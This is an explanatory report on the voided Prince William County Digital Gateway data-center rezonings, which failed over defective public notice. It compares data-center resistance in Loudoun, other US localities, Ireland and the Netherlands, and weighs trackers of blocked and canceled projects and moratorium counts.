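# The Prince William County data-center dispute and local resistance to AI computing

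## How the Prince William project was approved, voided and abandoned

The Prince William Digital Gateway was a proposed campus of up to 37 data centers on farmland in Prince William County, Virginia, in the outer suburbs of Washington. The county board approved it in December 2023. Neighbors sued over the newspaper notices for the board's meeting, and the courts ruled in their favor. The last developer abandoned the project in July 2026.

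A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Data centers have handled email, websites and company records for decades. AI has increased demand for them because training a large model means running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and every answer the finished model gives takes further computation. People in the field call the capacity for both AI compute. Northern Virginia's cluster of data centers is much older than this demand. DC Bar's *Data Center Boom* traces it to 1992, when several network companies set up one of the first internet exchanges in a Fairfax County office building. AOL and others soon invested in fiber and power lines in nearby Loudoun County.

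A Virginia county's comprehensive plan is a long-range guide to land use and does not itself permit anyone to build. Zoning determines what can be built on each parcel, and changing it (a rezoning) requires a vote of the county board. A developer who wants a rezoning usually offers "proffers", promises such as a height limit, which become part of the zoning law once the board accepts them. If the zoning allows a use "by right", an owner who meets the written standards can build without a board vote, but if it requires a special use permit, the board votes on each case.

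In 2016 Prince William County created a Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District covering office and industrial land near high-voltage lines, and allowed data centers there by right. The Digital Gateway site was outside that district, on land zoned for agriculture, so its developers needed rezonings.

### The proposal and the two sides

The idea came from landowners who hoped to sell to data-center developers and approached members of the county board in late 2020, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), a summary of a retrospective in Northern Virginia Magazine. In July 2021 the board agreed to consider amending the comprehensive plan for a wider area than the application had covered, and it adopted the amendment in November 2022.

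Three rezoning applications came next, described in Judge Stuart Raphael's 2026 opinion in *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association*, which later settled the case. The largest, Compass, covered 884 acres and allowed 11.5 million square feet of floor space. Digital Gateway North covered 534 acres and allowed 7 million square feet, and Digital Gateway South covered 342 acres and allowed 3.7 million. Together they covered 1,760 acres and allowed about 22 million square feet.

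The press often reports 2,100 acres instead, most likely because that is the area of the 2022 plan amendment, which included land that no developer later asked to rezone. Bloomberg Government's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) compares the site to two Central Parks, or a little under 1,700 acres, which is closer to the court's numbers.

Two companies were behind the applications. Compass Datacenters, backed by the asset manager Brookfield, planned the middle tract, and QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, planned the tracts to the north and south. Both build data centers for other companies to use, and Raphael names no intended tenant. The project predates ChatGPT by about two years. AI companies might well have taken some of the space by the time it opened, but the court's account gives no basis for calling it an AI training campus.

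Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board in 2023, told the magazine that the project was part of an effort to make the county less dependent on taxing homes. She also said the buildings would use air cooling and so need little water. The magazine reported a projected investment of $5 billion to $20 billion. QTS spoke of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of jobs, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

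Preservationists objected to the location. *Stop the Prince William Digital Gateway and Protect Manassas Battlefield*, from the American Battlefield Trust, describes the site as filling a narrow corridor between a state forest and Manassas National Battlefield Park, which protects Civil War ground. The trust's president told the magazine that some of the buildings would have stood on land the National Park Service defines as core battlefield. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a regional conservation group, pointed to the 14 planned substations and an estimated power demand of 3 to 6 gigawatts. Other critics asked why the county needed the site when it already had a district for data centers. Jeanine Lawson, a supervisor who voted against the 2022 plan amendment, called it "bold favoritism to big tech and a small group of landowners", Royal Examiner reported.

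The neighbors' case focused more on their home lives. One plaintiff, whose property was 130 feet from the Compass tract, testified about six homeschooled children and a well that runoff might pollute. Another kept 25 beehives, and a third had two polo horses that were frightened by noise. The developers had promised to limit noise at the edge of residential land to 60 decibels by day and 55 by night. Their presentation put woodland at about 15 decibels and conversation at about 60. The limits did not cover construction, or emergency generators during a power outage.

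These neighbors brought two lawsuits. The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 other landowners filed one, and 10 landowners filed the other, which is named for its first plaintiff, Katy Burke. The American Battlefield Trust joined the challenge. The Piedmont Environmental Council, the National Trust for Historic Preservation and the Coalition to Protect Prince William County were among the groups that filed a brief supporting the neighbors. Associations of home builders and commercial developers filed a brief for the other side.

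### The meeting of December 12, 2023

The planning commission, which advises the board, had recommended on November 8 that the board reject all three rezonings. The day before the hearing, the lawyer for the Burke plaintiffs wrote to the board that its public notice was defective and threatened to sue. The supervisors opened the meeting with a closed session on "probable litigation". Afterward, Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice. The motion failed, five to three.

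Six hours of presentations followed. County staff advised the board to deny all three applications, partly because the developers had not submitted the footprints of the individual buildings. The board then heard more than 17 hours of public comment. Early in the morning, while residents were still speaking, the developers submitted revised proffers. Staff told Lawson that they had not been able to vet the revisions thoroughly.

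Weir moved to deny the rezonings, but the motion failed on a 4-4 tie. Supervisor Victor Angry then moved to approve them, and that motion passed 4-3 with one abstention, apparently by a supervisor who had supported denial. The meeting ended at 1:14 p.m. on December 13, 27 hours after it began. Wheeler, whose term ended with the year, cast the deciding vote. Supervisor Yesli Vega suggested during the meeting that the majority was hurrying because Wheeler's term was about to end.

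### The newspaper ads

A Virginia county must advertise a zoning change in a newspaper before adopting it. Two sets of rules applied that December, because the state legislature had revised its law in July and the county had not yet updated its ordinance to match. State law required at least two ads, with at least six days between the first and the second, and the first could run no more than 14 days before the vote. The county ordinance had the same six-day rule and also required the hearing to be at least five days after the second ad. Both required the ads to state where readers could examine the text of the proposal.

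The county planned ads in The Washington Post for November 28 and December 5. On November 20 the board's clerk emailed the text to the newspaper, which quoted $7,509.48 and asked for confirmation by 3 p.m. the next day. The clerk did not reply, and the November 28 ad never ran. The county kept its hearing date and placed ads on December 2, 5 and 9 instead.

| Ads | Days between them (at least 6) | Days from second ad to hearing (at least 5) | Timing |
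|---|---|---|---|
| November 28 and December 5 (planned) | 7 | 7 | Meets both rules |
| December 2 and 5 | 3 | 7 | Breaks the six-day rule |
| December 2 and 9 | 7 | 3 | Breaks the five-day rule |
| December 5 and 9 | 4 | 3 | Breaks both |

For a hearing on December 12, the second ad had to appear by December 7, so the first had to appear by December 1. The county ran its first ad on December 2, so no later ad could have met the notice requirement for that hearing date.

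The county blamed the newspaper, citing a state law that excuses late notice when a newspaper fails to publish a correct and timely request. Raphael answered that the exception covers a newspaper's mistake, and the trial judge had found that the clerk made this one.

The missed email does not explain a second defect, which was that the clerk did not receive the proposed ordinances until December 7. Kara Klaas, a witness, had taken the ad to the clerk's office on December 4 and asked for the documents, and was told they would not be ready until the 7th. Raphael held that the text must be available there when the ad runs, so the ads of December 2 and 5 failed on this ground too. By the same reasoning, the ads originally planned for November 28 and December 5 would also have failed unless someone had finished the documents sooner. The "clerical error" in Bloomberg Government's headline was therefore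 only part of the problem.

Three of the Oak Valley plaintiffs had spoken at the hearing, but Raphael ruled that they could still object that the county had advertised it badly. Under Virginia law, anyone who knew of a hearing or took part in it loses the right to object that the county failed to send them written notice. Raphael confined that waiver to the letters a county owes to affected and adjacent landowners. The newspaper ads protect the public at large, and a county has no power to pass a zoning ordinance until it has run them properly. He asked whether, if one resident's attendance could cure bad ads, it would also cure a failure to advertise at all. The challenge to one of the three rezonings, Digital Gateway South, depended on this ruling because Stephanie Chartrand, the only plaintiff who lived close enough to bring it, had spoken at the hearing.

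The legislature has since dropped the six-day rule. The current Code of Virginia's *Advertisement of plans, ordinances, etc* requires two ads, the first no more than 28 days before the meeting and the second at least five days before. The ads of December 2 and 5 would meet these timing requirements today, but they would still fail over the missing documents because a county must still tell readers where they can examine the text.

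### The rulings and the withdrawals

Two judges of the same county court reached opposite results. Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed the Burke suit after a hearing in October 2024, reasoning that the newspaper had failed to print a proper request. Judge Kimberly Irving heard evidence about the emails during a five-day trial in the Oak Valley case in June 2025. In August, she ruled that all three rezonings were void ab initio, meaning they had never been legally valid. The board and both developers appealed.

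On March 31, 2026, the Court of Appeals of Virginia upheld Irving's judgment and reversed Hudson's. Its one correction to Irving's ruling concerned who could sue. Irving had let anyone who lived near one tract challenge all three, but the appeals court required a nearby plaintiff with a specific injury for each tract, and found one for each. Raphael wrote that the public debate over data centers did not influence the result.

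The county gave up first, when its supervisors voted unanimously on April 14 not to appeal further (Boleman, 2026, *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*). It had spent more than $1.6 million on legal fees, according to the American Battlefield Trust. Compass pulled out the same month. QTS went on alone and asked the Supreme Court of Virginia to hear the case, but withdrew its petition on July 2. Potomac Local News reported that QTS said it had decided "after careful consideration" to terminate the project and would wind it down responsibly. The company also pointed to its long-term investments in Virginia and the tax revenue and jobs the campus would have brought.

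### Dulles South and the September vote

Five days later, on July 7, the board unanimously turned down a campus with nearly twice as much floor space. The Dulles South Innovation Center would have put 43 million square feet on the county's western side, according to Potomac Local News' *Data Centers Blocked in Prince William + Stafford Tax Warning* (2026). WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026) describes the vote as the denial of a comprehensive plan amendment. Potomac Local News' preview from the day before, *Prince William Supervisors to Decide on 1,940-Acre Data Center Proposal Tuesday* (2026), more precisely describes it as a decision on whether to initiate an amendment. The supervisors therefore declined to begin the amendment process, a step the board had approved for the Digital Gateway in July 2021.

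Neither defeat affected the data centers that developers could build by right inside the overlay district. In *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia's data center capital*, Wittenberg (2026) left open whether they were a turning point for the Virginia county with the fastest-growing data-center market. Supervisor Kenny Boddye had already asked staff to begin abolishing the overlay, calling it "an outdated planning tool" in Occoquan District's *From Fast-Track to Fair Review*, and the board voted unanimously on September 22 to change it.

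Reports of how far the change goes are inconsistent. Lewis, in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*, writes that the board ended by-right approval countywide, but also that new data centers will need a special use permit if they fall outside the opportunity zones. The second statement is closer to Prince William County's own account, *DPA2026-00006*, in which the overlay remains in a reduced form. Land that was in the overlay on September 21 can stay if it meets one of five criteria, four of which had to be met by the day of adoption.

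The draft attached to the Prince William Board of County Supervisors' June resolution, *Res. No. 26-374* (2026), shows the likely criteria, though the final wording may differ. It let an owner keep the by-right route if, by adoption day, the county had accepted proffers for a data center on the land, approved a preliminary or final site plan, or issued a binding ruling that the use was lawful. The owner also had to have spent a substantial amount on the project. A fifth criterion gave owners another 90 days to file an application. If that period survived into the adopted ordinance, it runs until December 21, 2026. Everyone else in the old overlay needs a special use permit.

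This would have made no difference to the Digital Gateway, which never had a by-right route.

### What ended the project

One explanation for the project's end is that the courts stopped it over a notice error. Betsy Merritt, deputy general counsel of the National Trust for Historic Preservation, told the magazine that public opposition, and the board's respect for it, "was ultimately what killed the project itself". She said that by the time of the ruling, voters had removed the supervisors who backed the project, and a new board would never have approved it again.

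Merritt's version is too simple. Angry, who made the motion for approval in 2023, was still on the board and voting in June 2026. The board that took over in January 2024 did not repeal the rezonings, and it paid lawyers to defend them for more than two years, through a trial and an appeal. The change of board did not stop the project, and without Irving's ruling the developers would still have held valid approvals.

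The ruling struck down three ordinances because of how the county had advertised them, but it did not forbid the project. The 2022 plan amendment still stood because the Supreme Court of Virginia had refused in December 2025 to hear a challenge to it. The timing rules for ads had also become easier to meet. The developers could have applied again, gone through new hearings before the planning commission and the board, and asked for another vote with proper notice.

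The board never held a new vote, most likely because the developers did not expect to win one. They had won in 2023 by a single vote, cast by a chair who was about to leave, and Raphael noted that it was unclear whether the project would have passed even then if the board had postponed the hearing. The board's unanimous decision not to appeal is weaker evidence than it seems, because a board can drop a losing case just to save money. Its rejection of Dulles South is better evidence, although it came after QTS had left. Potomac Local News reported that the reconstituted board also rejected a much smaller rezoning outside the overlay, for two data centers on 58 acres near Bristow.

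Money and the site may also have contributed to the project's abandonment. CoStar News' *Brookfield unit drops out of giant data center development project in Virginia* (2026) links Compass's exit to community opposition and to resistance in state government to tax incentives. Lifton (2026), in *Doomed from the start*, blames a badly chosen site and infrastructure limits that no one could fix. That explanation is harder to reconcile with the actions of QTS, which still thought the site was worth litigating over for another three months after the appeals court ruled.

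The ruling voided the approval, and county politics made a second one unlikely. The legal and political problems were also linked by the timing of the hearing in December 2023. The appeals court found that nothing in the county's rules prevented a postponement. With the documents ready on December 7, ads on that day and on December 14 would have allowed a properly advertised hearing on December 19, while Wheeler was still chair. By the time Weir made his motion on December 12, the same notice schedule would have put the earliest possible hearing on December 24, and in practice probably in January, under a different board.

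## How Loudoun County, other states and other countries compare

Opponents of the Digital Gateway won because a court voided one vote and the county board never held another. Elsewhere opponents have relied on bargaining, elections, open-meetings law and the limits of the electricity grid, and in some places they have lost. The disputes compared here are all well known, and reporters seldom cover a campus that a town approved without a fight or that a developer dropped before applying. The comparison can therefore show that a way of blocking a data center can work, but not how often it does.

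The same four questions apply to every place: who could refuse data centers, by what legal means, what the community stood to gain, and what happened. Loudoun County, Prince William's northern neighbor, has the longest record on all four. Its government welcomed data centers for about 25 years before turning against new ones.

### How Loudoun filled with data centers

The fiber that companies laid in the 1990s gave Loudoun very fast connections. In 2000 the county's zoning administrator determined that data centers counted as office buildings, according to DC Bar. Developers could then build data centers by right wherever offices were allowed, and the county tells residents that it has to approve any by-right application that meets the ordinance.

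The 2008 housing crisis gave Loudoun County a reason to recruit data centers. Its economic development director, Buddy Rizer, recalled in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center alley has lessons to teach* (2025) that about 81% of the county's tax revenue then depended on homes. Rizer told City Journal that Loudoun already had fiber, power and empty buildings, and that data centers bring in taxes without straining public services. The county had 5 million square feet of data centers by 2013, according to GlobeSt's *Northern Virginia becomes hot data center hub* (2013). The county's recent count was about 233 buildings and 56.5 million square feet, according to Hong's *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan* (2026). Much of this space is around Ashburn, in the area known as Data Center Alley.

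Suitable industrial land in Loudoun began to run out around 2015. Michael Turner, the board's vice chair, told DC Bar that companies turned to office parks, which the county had meant to sit among houses. A 2014 zoning amendment had confirmed data centers as a by-right use in five of the county's 41 zoning districts. The board changed its design standards the same year but left out significant noise testing and large setbacks, both of which residents had raised. Some companies held their land for years before building. By 2022 they were using rights from an ordinance the county had not thoroughly updated since 2003, and residents were learning what could be built next door.

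### What the two counties earn

Data centers bring Loudoun County tax revenue without adding children to its schools. The county taxes a data center's land and building at $0.805 per $100 of assessed value and the equipment inside at $4.15 per $100, according to Blue Ridge Leader. At those rates, a building assessed at $100 million yields $805,000 a year, and servers assessed at the same value yield $4.15 million.

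These taxes produced about $1.2 billion in fiscal 2026, which Hong puts at 39% of the county's budget. DC Bar reports a projection of $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027. One cent on the real property tax rate was worth $17.3 million in the proposed fiscal 2026 budget, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Replacing the $1.2 billion through that tax alone would require adding roughly 69 cents to the 80.5-cent rate. The actual increase would be larger because part of the $17.3 million comes from taxes on data-center buildings.

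That calculation measures how much the county depends on data centers, not how much revenue it would lose by refusing new projects, since existing data centers would still be taxed. The dependence is also risky because the equipment can lose value. Loudoun set up a stabilization fund in 2023 to guard against swings in data-center revenue, and the proposed 2026 budget put $47.7 million into it. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) reports that data centers make up 71% of business property in the county and describes the tax base as extremely imbalanced.

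Prince William started later and has grown quickly. According to All Virginia News, former board chair Ann Wheeler told Northern Virginia Magazine that her first budget, for fiscal 2020, projected about $65 million from data centers. The fiscal 2027 budget projects about $550 million, equal to about 28% of the $1.949 billion in general revenues in Prince William County's *FY2027 Budget*.

| | Loudoun | Prince William |
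|---|---|---|
| Data-center buildings | About 233 (2026) | 44 completed (January 2024) |
| Data-center revenue | $1.2 billion in fiscal 2026; $1.3 billion projected for 2027 | $65 million projected for fiscal 2020; $550 million for 2027 |
| Tax on computer equipment, per $100 | $4.15 | $4.50 |
| Tax on real property, per $100 | $0.805 | $0.865 |

The building count for Prince William comes from the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025), which also lists more than 4 million square feet then under construction. Supervisor Kenny Boddye explained in Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* that the county raised its equipment tax rate from $4.15 this year to shift more of the tax burden from residents to data centers. The county's data-center revenue rose more than eightfold in seven years, with no buildings on the Digital Gateway site. By refusing that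 campus, the county gave up possible future income, but it still has revenue from other data centers.

### Why the tax argument stopped working

All property-tax payers in Loudoun benefit from the data centers, but the noise and power lines affect particular neighborhoods. Greg Pirio, who lives 200 yards from a Vantage data center in Sterling, described to DC Bar a high-pitched whine followed by a lower sound. The building runs on eight gas turbines because it has no grid connection yet. Vantage calls the turbines temporary and says it has added soundproofing. In Ashburn, Vicky Hu has been fighting a 185-foot transmission pole planned for her backyard. The State Corporation Commission, Virginia's utility regulator, approves the routes of such lines, so the county board cannot settle that dispute.

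Turner said supervisors used to answer complaints by telling callers that Loudoun's taxes were about 25% lower than anywhere else in the Washington area. At current rates, the gap with Prince William is only 7%, although Prince William now has a great deal of data-center money too, and actual bills also depend on home values. Phyllis Randall, who chairs the Loudoun board, said the argument had once satisfied people. *Loudoun County supervisors shake up data center regulations* (Janney, 2025) quotes her describing a different response: "I will pay more. Stop building these."

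Callers to a supervisor are a self-selected group, and nobody had asked them to pay the extra 69 cents. But they were objecting to another data center, which the county could refuse without giving up the revenue it already had. A large existing tax base may even make refusal easier, whereas a county with no data centers gives up its first big payment by refusing.

### Loudoun's reversal

On March 18, 2025, Loudoun's board voted 7-2 to end by-right approval of data centers. A new data center now needs a special exception, the county's name for a special use permit, with hearings before the planning commission and the board. Supervisor Caleb Kershner, who voted no, called the result "Loudoun County Zoning roulette" and said the uncertainty would hurt businesses well beyond the data-center industry.

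The change allowed supervisors to reject data-center proposals but did not require them to. Vantage had earlier sought and received a rezoning and a special exception to enlarge its Sterling project from about 354,500 to 803,000 square feet.

A second vote that night, 5-4, protected applications already in the system. To qualify, a company had to have applied by February 12, 2025, for a site more than 500 feet from homes, and had to pursue the application diligently without substantial changes. Turner counted 24 such applications. County staff estimated that Loudoun had about 46 million square feet of data centers built or with a building permit, and room for another 61.5 million. They warned that the second figure did not account for limits such as transmission capacity, so much of that space may never be built.

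The exemption itself came under dispute in September 2026. Supervisors Juli Briskman and Laura TeKrony wanted 23 unbuilt projects to go through the same hearings and board vote as other projects, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. Their proposal would have put an expiration date on the projects' protected status. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, warned that it would damage the county's reputation with business. The board postponed the matter to October 6 and asked the county attorney for advice, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*. Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy, a local environmental group, had argued in 2025 that the exemption was unnecessary because state law already protects owners who have acquired vested rights. Those rights are also a reason not to revoke the exemption, since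 a company that holds them could sue.

Amazon's withdrawal in October came about through a bargain. The company had bought George Washington University's 122-acre campus in Ashburn for $427 million and applied to put up four data centers, with more than 800,000 square feet between them. Residents, students and Briskman objected. Potomac Local News' *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn* (2026) lists what the company agreed to:

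- withdraw the application and give up any legal action to build data centers there;
- donate 25 acres, worth about $65 million, for an arts center and an indoor sports facility;
- pay $5 million into the county's housing fund;
- rezone the remaining land for housing and other uses, in a district that bars data centers even by special exception.

Amazon keeps about 97 acres, and the county will speed up the rezoning, though Randall expects it to take about a year. Amazon also has more to lose in Loudoun than most developers. It told Hong that it had invested more than $63 billion in the county since 2011, and it will presumably need the board's goodwill for other projects. A developer with no other business in the county would have less reason to accept such terms.

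### The November pause

In July, Briskman had asked for a general pause while the county finished new standards for noise, diesel generators, on-site power and substations. The board voted 6-1 on July 22 to have staff study one. County Attorney Leo Rogers told supervisors that Virginia law allows moratoria only in narrow circumstances, such as the water crisis during which Virginia Beach delayed building permits. He added that a pause probably could not cover applications that staff approve administratively, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026).

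The board approved a pause on November 17. EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación de nuevos* (2026) reports a 12-month pause, approved seven to one with one abstention. *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects* (Cornfield, 2026) also gives 12 months. *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026), from the night of the vote, gives ten. Twelve is more likely, since the later accounts agree on it.

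The pause covers "legislative" applications, which the board itself decides, for data centers and electrical substations. The board may exempt applications when grid reliability is at stake. This scope closely follows Rogers's advice. The board has discretion over special exceptions, unlike by-right approvals, and it is putting off using that discretion while it rewrites its policies. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this distinction, and the Data Center Coalition has warned of lawsuits.

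The pause therefore doesn't cover the exempted projects in staff review or buildings already under construction. In its first year, it will mainly affect projects that would have broken ground later. The standards needed before it can end are also behind schedule. In *Loudoun County, Virginia, Eliminates By-Right Data Center Development* (April 2025), Schneider and Stolley expected that work to take about 14 months, but the planning commission is not due to consider a draft until February 2027.

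Counties across the Potomac in Maryland can stop issuing data-center permits, while Loudoun has had to work around by-right applications. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which a local government has only the powers the state has given it. Maryland grants its counties home rule, which gives them broader authority over their own affairs. Montgomery County began with a six-month pause by executive order in June. Its council then unanimously approved an 18-month moratorium on permits for data centers that draw at least 25 megawatts, S&P Global (2026) reported.

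### Other routes, and other endings

| Place | Who could refuse | Legal means | Expected local gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botetourt County, Virginia | A judge | Open-meetings and records law | Land sale and taxes | Judge halted construction and ordered a hearing |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | County commission; state permit officials | Vote on bonds; air permits | $360 million over 30 years | County approved; project delayed |
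| Saline Township, Michigan | Township board | Refusal to rezone | About $14 million under a settlement | Board refused, then settled |
| Dublin, Ireland | Grid operator and energy regulator | Refusal of grid connections | Jobs and business taxes | Near-halt, then conditional reopening |
| Zeewolde, Netherlands | Town council; national government | Zoning; control of state land | Jobs and local income | Meta withdrew |

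Botetourt, a county in western Virginia, is the closest match to Prince William. A resident sued the county's supervisors, its economic development authority and Google's property developer, arguing that they had broken open-meeting and public-records laws. In November 2026 a judge stopped construction and ordered a public hearing (Dickens, 2026, *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County, orders public hearing*). In both counties the challengers objected to how officials had reached their decision. But Google had already started building, so delay costs it more than it cost the Gateway's developers. The hearing can still end in approval, unless Botetourt's board turns against its project as Prince William's did.

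Opposition, permits and power supply have delayed Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico that OpenAI and Oracle plan to use, since it won local approval. In September 2025 the commissioners of Doña Ana County voted 4-1 to authorize up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for the project. The county does not have to repay investors in such bonds, which attract developers mainly because they bring an exemption from property tax. In place of the tax, the developers offered the county $360 million over 30 years. That averages $12 million a year, about 1% of what Loudoun collects from all its data centers. Residents and environmental groups challenged the approval in court. The developers also planned to generate their own power from gas, so the campus needed state air permits as well.

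The board of Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, voted 4-1 in September 2025 against rezoning farmland for Related Digital, a data-center developer. The company and the landowners sued, claiming that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The board settled within weeks, and no judge ruled that the township was wrong. A consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its order, let the project go ahead in return for limits on the site and about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes. OpenAI and Oracle then announced the site as part of Stargate, their joint data-center program, with a planned capacity of more than a gigawatt. State regulators approved its power contracts in December 2025.

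A township with a few thousand residents can hardly afford a long case against a developer of that size, which makes its legal right to refuse less useful. Loudoun has far more money for lawyers, but even its board hesitated over the 23 exempted projects because it feared being sued.

### Dublin and Zeewolde

Around Dublin, the grid operator blocked new data centers more effectively than local politicians did. Data centers used about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, had already indicated that it would offer them no new connections in the Dublin region until about 2028. Councillors in South Dublin voted in 2022 to ban new data centers through their development plan, but a national minister ordered them to reverse the ban.

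The grid limit lasted longer because no vote or ministerial order could add the missing capacity. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator replaced the near-halt with conditions. A large new data center must have enough generation or storage on or near its site to match its demand, and after a transition period at least 80% of the electricity it uses each year must come from new renewable sources in Ireland. Companies that can finance their own power plants now have a way to build in Ireland again, although local grid constraints still count against sites around Dublin.

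In December 2021, the council of Zeewolde, a small Dutch municipality, voted 11-8 to let Meta build what would have been the country's largest data center on 166 hectares of farmland. In March 2022, a party that opposed the project came first in the local elections. The Dutch Senate urged the national government, which owned part of the site, to hold off on selling it. Meta suspended its plans that month and dropped them in July.

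The election and the Senate's intervention came within days of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The new council would have had to undo a zoning decision, whereas the state could decline to sell. The national government had also temporarily halted very large data centers in February 2022, and it later restricted new ones, with few exceptions, to two areas in the north of the country. Zeewolde is outside both, so a future council that wanted such a project could no longer approve one on its own.

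## What project counts, polls and construction figures show about pace and location

Resistance can stop a planned data center for good, delay it, or move it to another site. If a developer cancels a campus in one county and builds it in another, the first county loses the tax revenue and the industry loses time, but the country ends up with the same amount of AI compute.

Trackers of individual proposals can record that a project has stopped or stalled. They seldom show whether the developer later built the same capacity elsewhere. National construction totals include projects that moved, but they can't show how much developers would have built if nobody had objected.

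### Counts of stopped and stalled projects

The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. In the second quarter the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the group counted 48 projects worth $156 billion in all of 2025.

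Two other trackers count only cancellations. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on a continuous survey of public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, found 16 cancellations in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). Of the 16, local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

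| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $130 billion |
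| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap's value for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Relae's 16 projects average $4 billion each, so the whole gap could come from a few very large campuses that only one tracker included.

Data Center Watch adds blocked and delayed projects together, so a campus delayed by six months counts as much as one that will never be built. The same project can also be counted in more than one period. The Digital Gateway's setbacks were spread over nearly a year, so a tracker could reasonably have listed it as delayed in one quarter and blocked in another. Heatmap reports that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 ended in cancellation, which gives a rough idea of the split.

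The dollar values are also uncertain. They are what developers said they would spend, often before they had a tenant or a power supply, and only about 60% of projects disclose a figure. Heatmap compares its $260 billion in cancellations for 2026 with the $800 billion or more that the largest technology companies expect to spend that year. The ratio is not the share of investment lost, because the cancellation total includes the full value of each campus, including money its developer would have spent years later.

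The reason a project ended is often unclear. Natelli Investments withdrew a 250-megawatt proposal in Wake County, North Carolina, citing zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also been protesting over water, air quality and costs, as Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Data center hate is snowballing*. If the protests led to the zoning changes, then opposition ended the project, but the developer's explanation doesn't establish whether they did. Relae's five withdrawals are similarly hard to explain. A developer that has no customer may be willing to let local opponents take credit for a withdrawal.

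Data Center Watch sells reports on the risk it measures, Heatmap sells a similar data service, and alarming totals help sell both. The totals may still be accurate, but Data Center Watch's project-level data is in a paid report, so most people who quote its totals can't check them.

### The claim of a "structural shift"

Data Center Watch described the first quarter as a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike. It argued that communities had learned how to fight projects, that legislatures had become involved, and that the number of opposition groups had more than doubled in three months, from 396 to 833. In the next quarter, the number of affected projects fell by 40% and their value by 48%, while the number of groups rose only to 843.

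Even so, the second quarter had nearly four times as many projects as the 2025 quarterly average of 12, and their value was 1.7 times the average of $39 billion. Heatmap's figures suggest another rise in the third quarter, when the value of canceled projects exceeded the total for all of 2025. The evidence indicates more conflict than in 2025, but it does not show steady growth from quarter to quarter.

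It is harder to tell whether the higher level will last. Data Center Watch began tracking only in 2023, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026), so its "record" covers about three years. Developers have also been proposing more projects, so the count would rise even if opponents won the same share of fights. TechSpot reports that opposition affected more than half of the large projects the group began tracking in the second quarter. That share is not a reliable success rate if, as is probable, a group that tracks opposition hears about contested projects first.

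### What a moratorium count measures

Michael Bommarito, a legal-technology researcher, keeps a survey of local moratoria. It recorded 173 new ones in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). An earlier version, *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), had counted 222 in 30 states by the end of April. About 207 covered data centers, and the rest covered other subjects, such as battery storage. The survey's website, also called *Moratorium Nation* (2026), listed 148 as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as expired, replaced or rescinded.

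Bommarito used AI agents to search for ordinances, minutes and news articles. A small township that publishes nothing online is likely to be missing, so the total should be treated as a lower bound, according to the survey's *Known gaps and limitations* page. GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings, had counted 632 jurisdictions by September, a much higher total, according to *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026).

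Most of these pauses are short, with a median of one year in Bommarito's data. Some ended with local governments allowing data centers. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks because it had created a zoning district for the industry. In Howell Township, also in Michigan, a developer withdrew its rezoning request for a $1 billion campus after the township adopted a six-month moratorium.

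Many other moratoria had no project to stop. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one through 2031 without a specific proposal before it, and Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers had approached neighboring towns, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) cite four Indiana counties that have moratoria but no data centers. They also found less than 5 megawatts planned in Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban in April. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-center construction.

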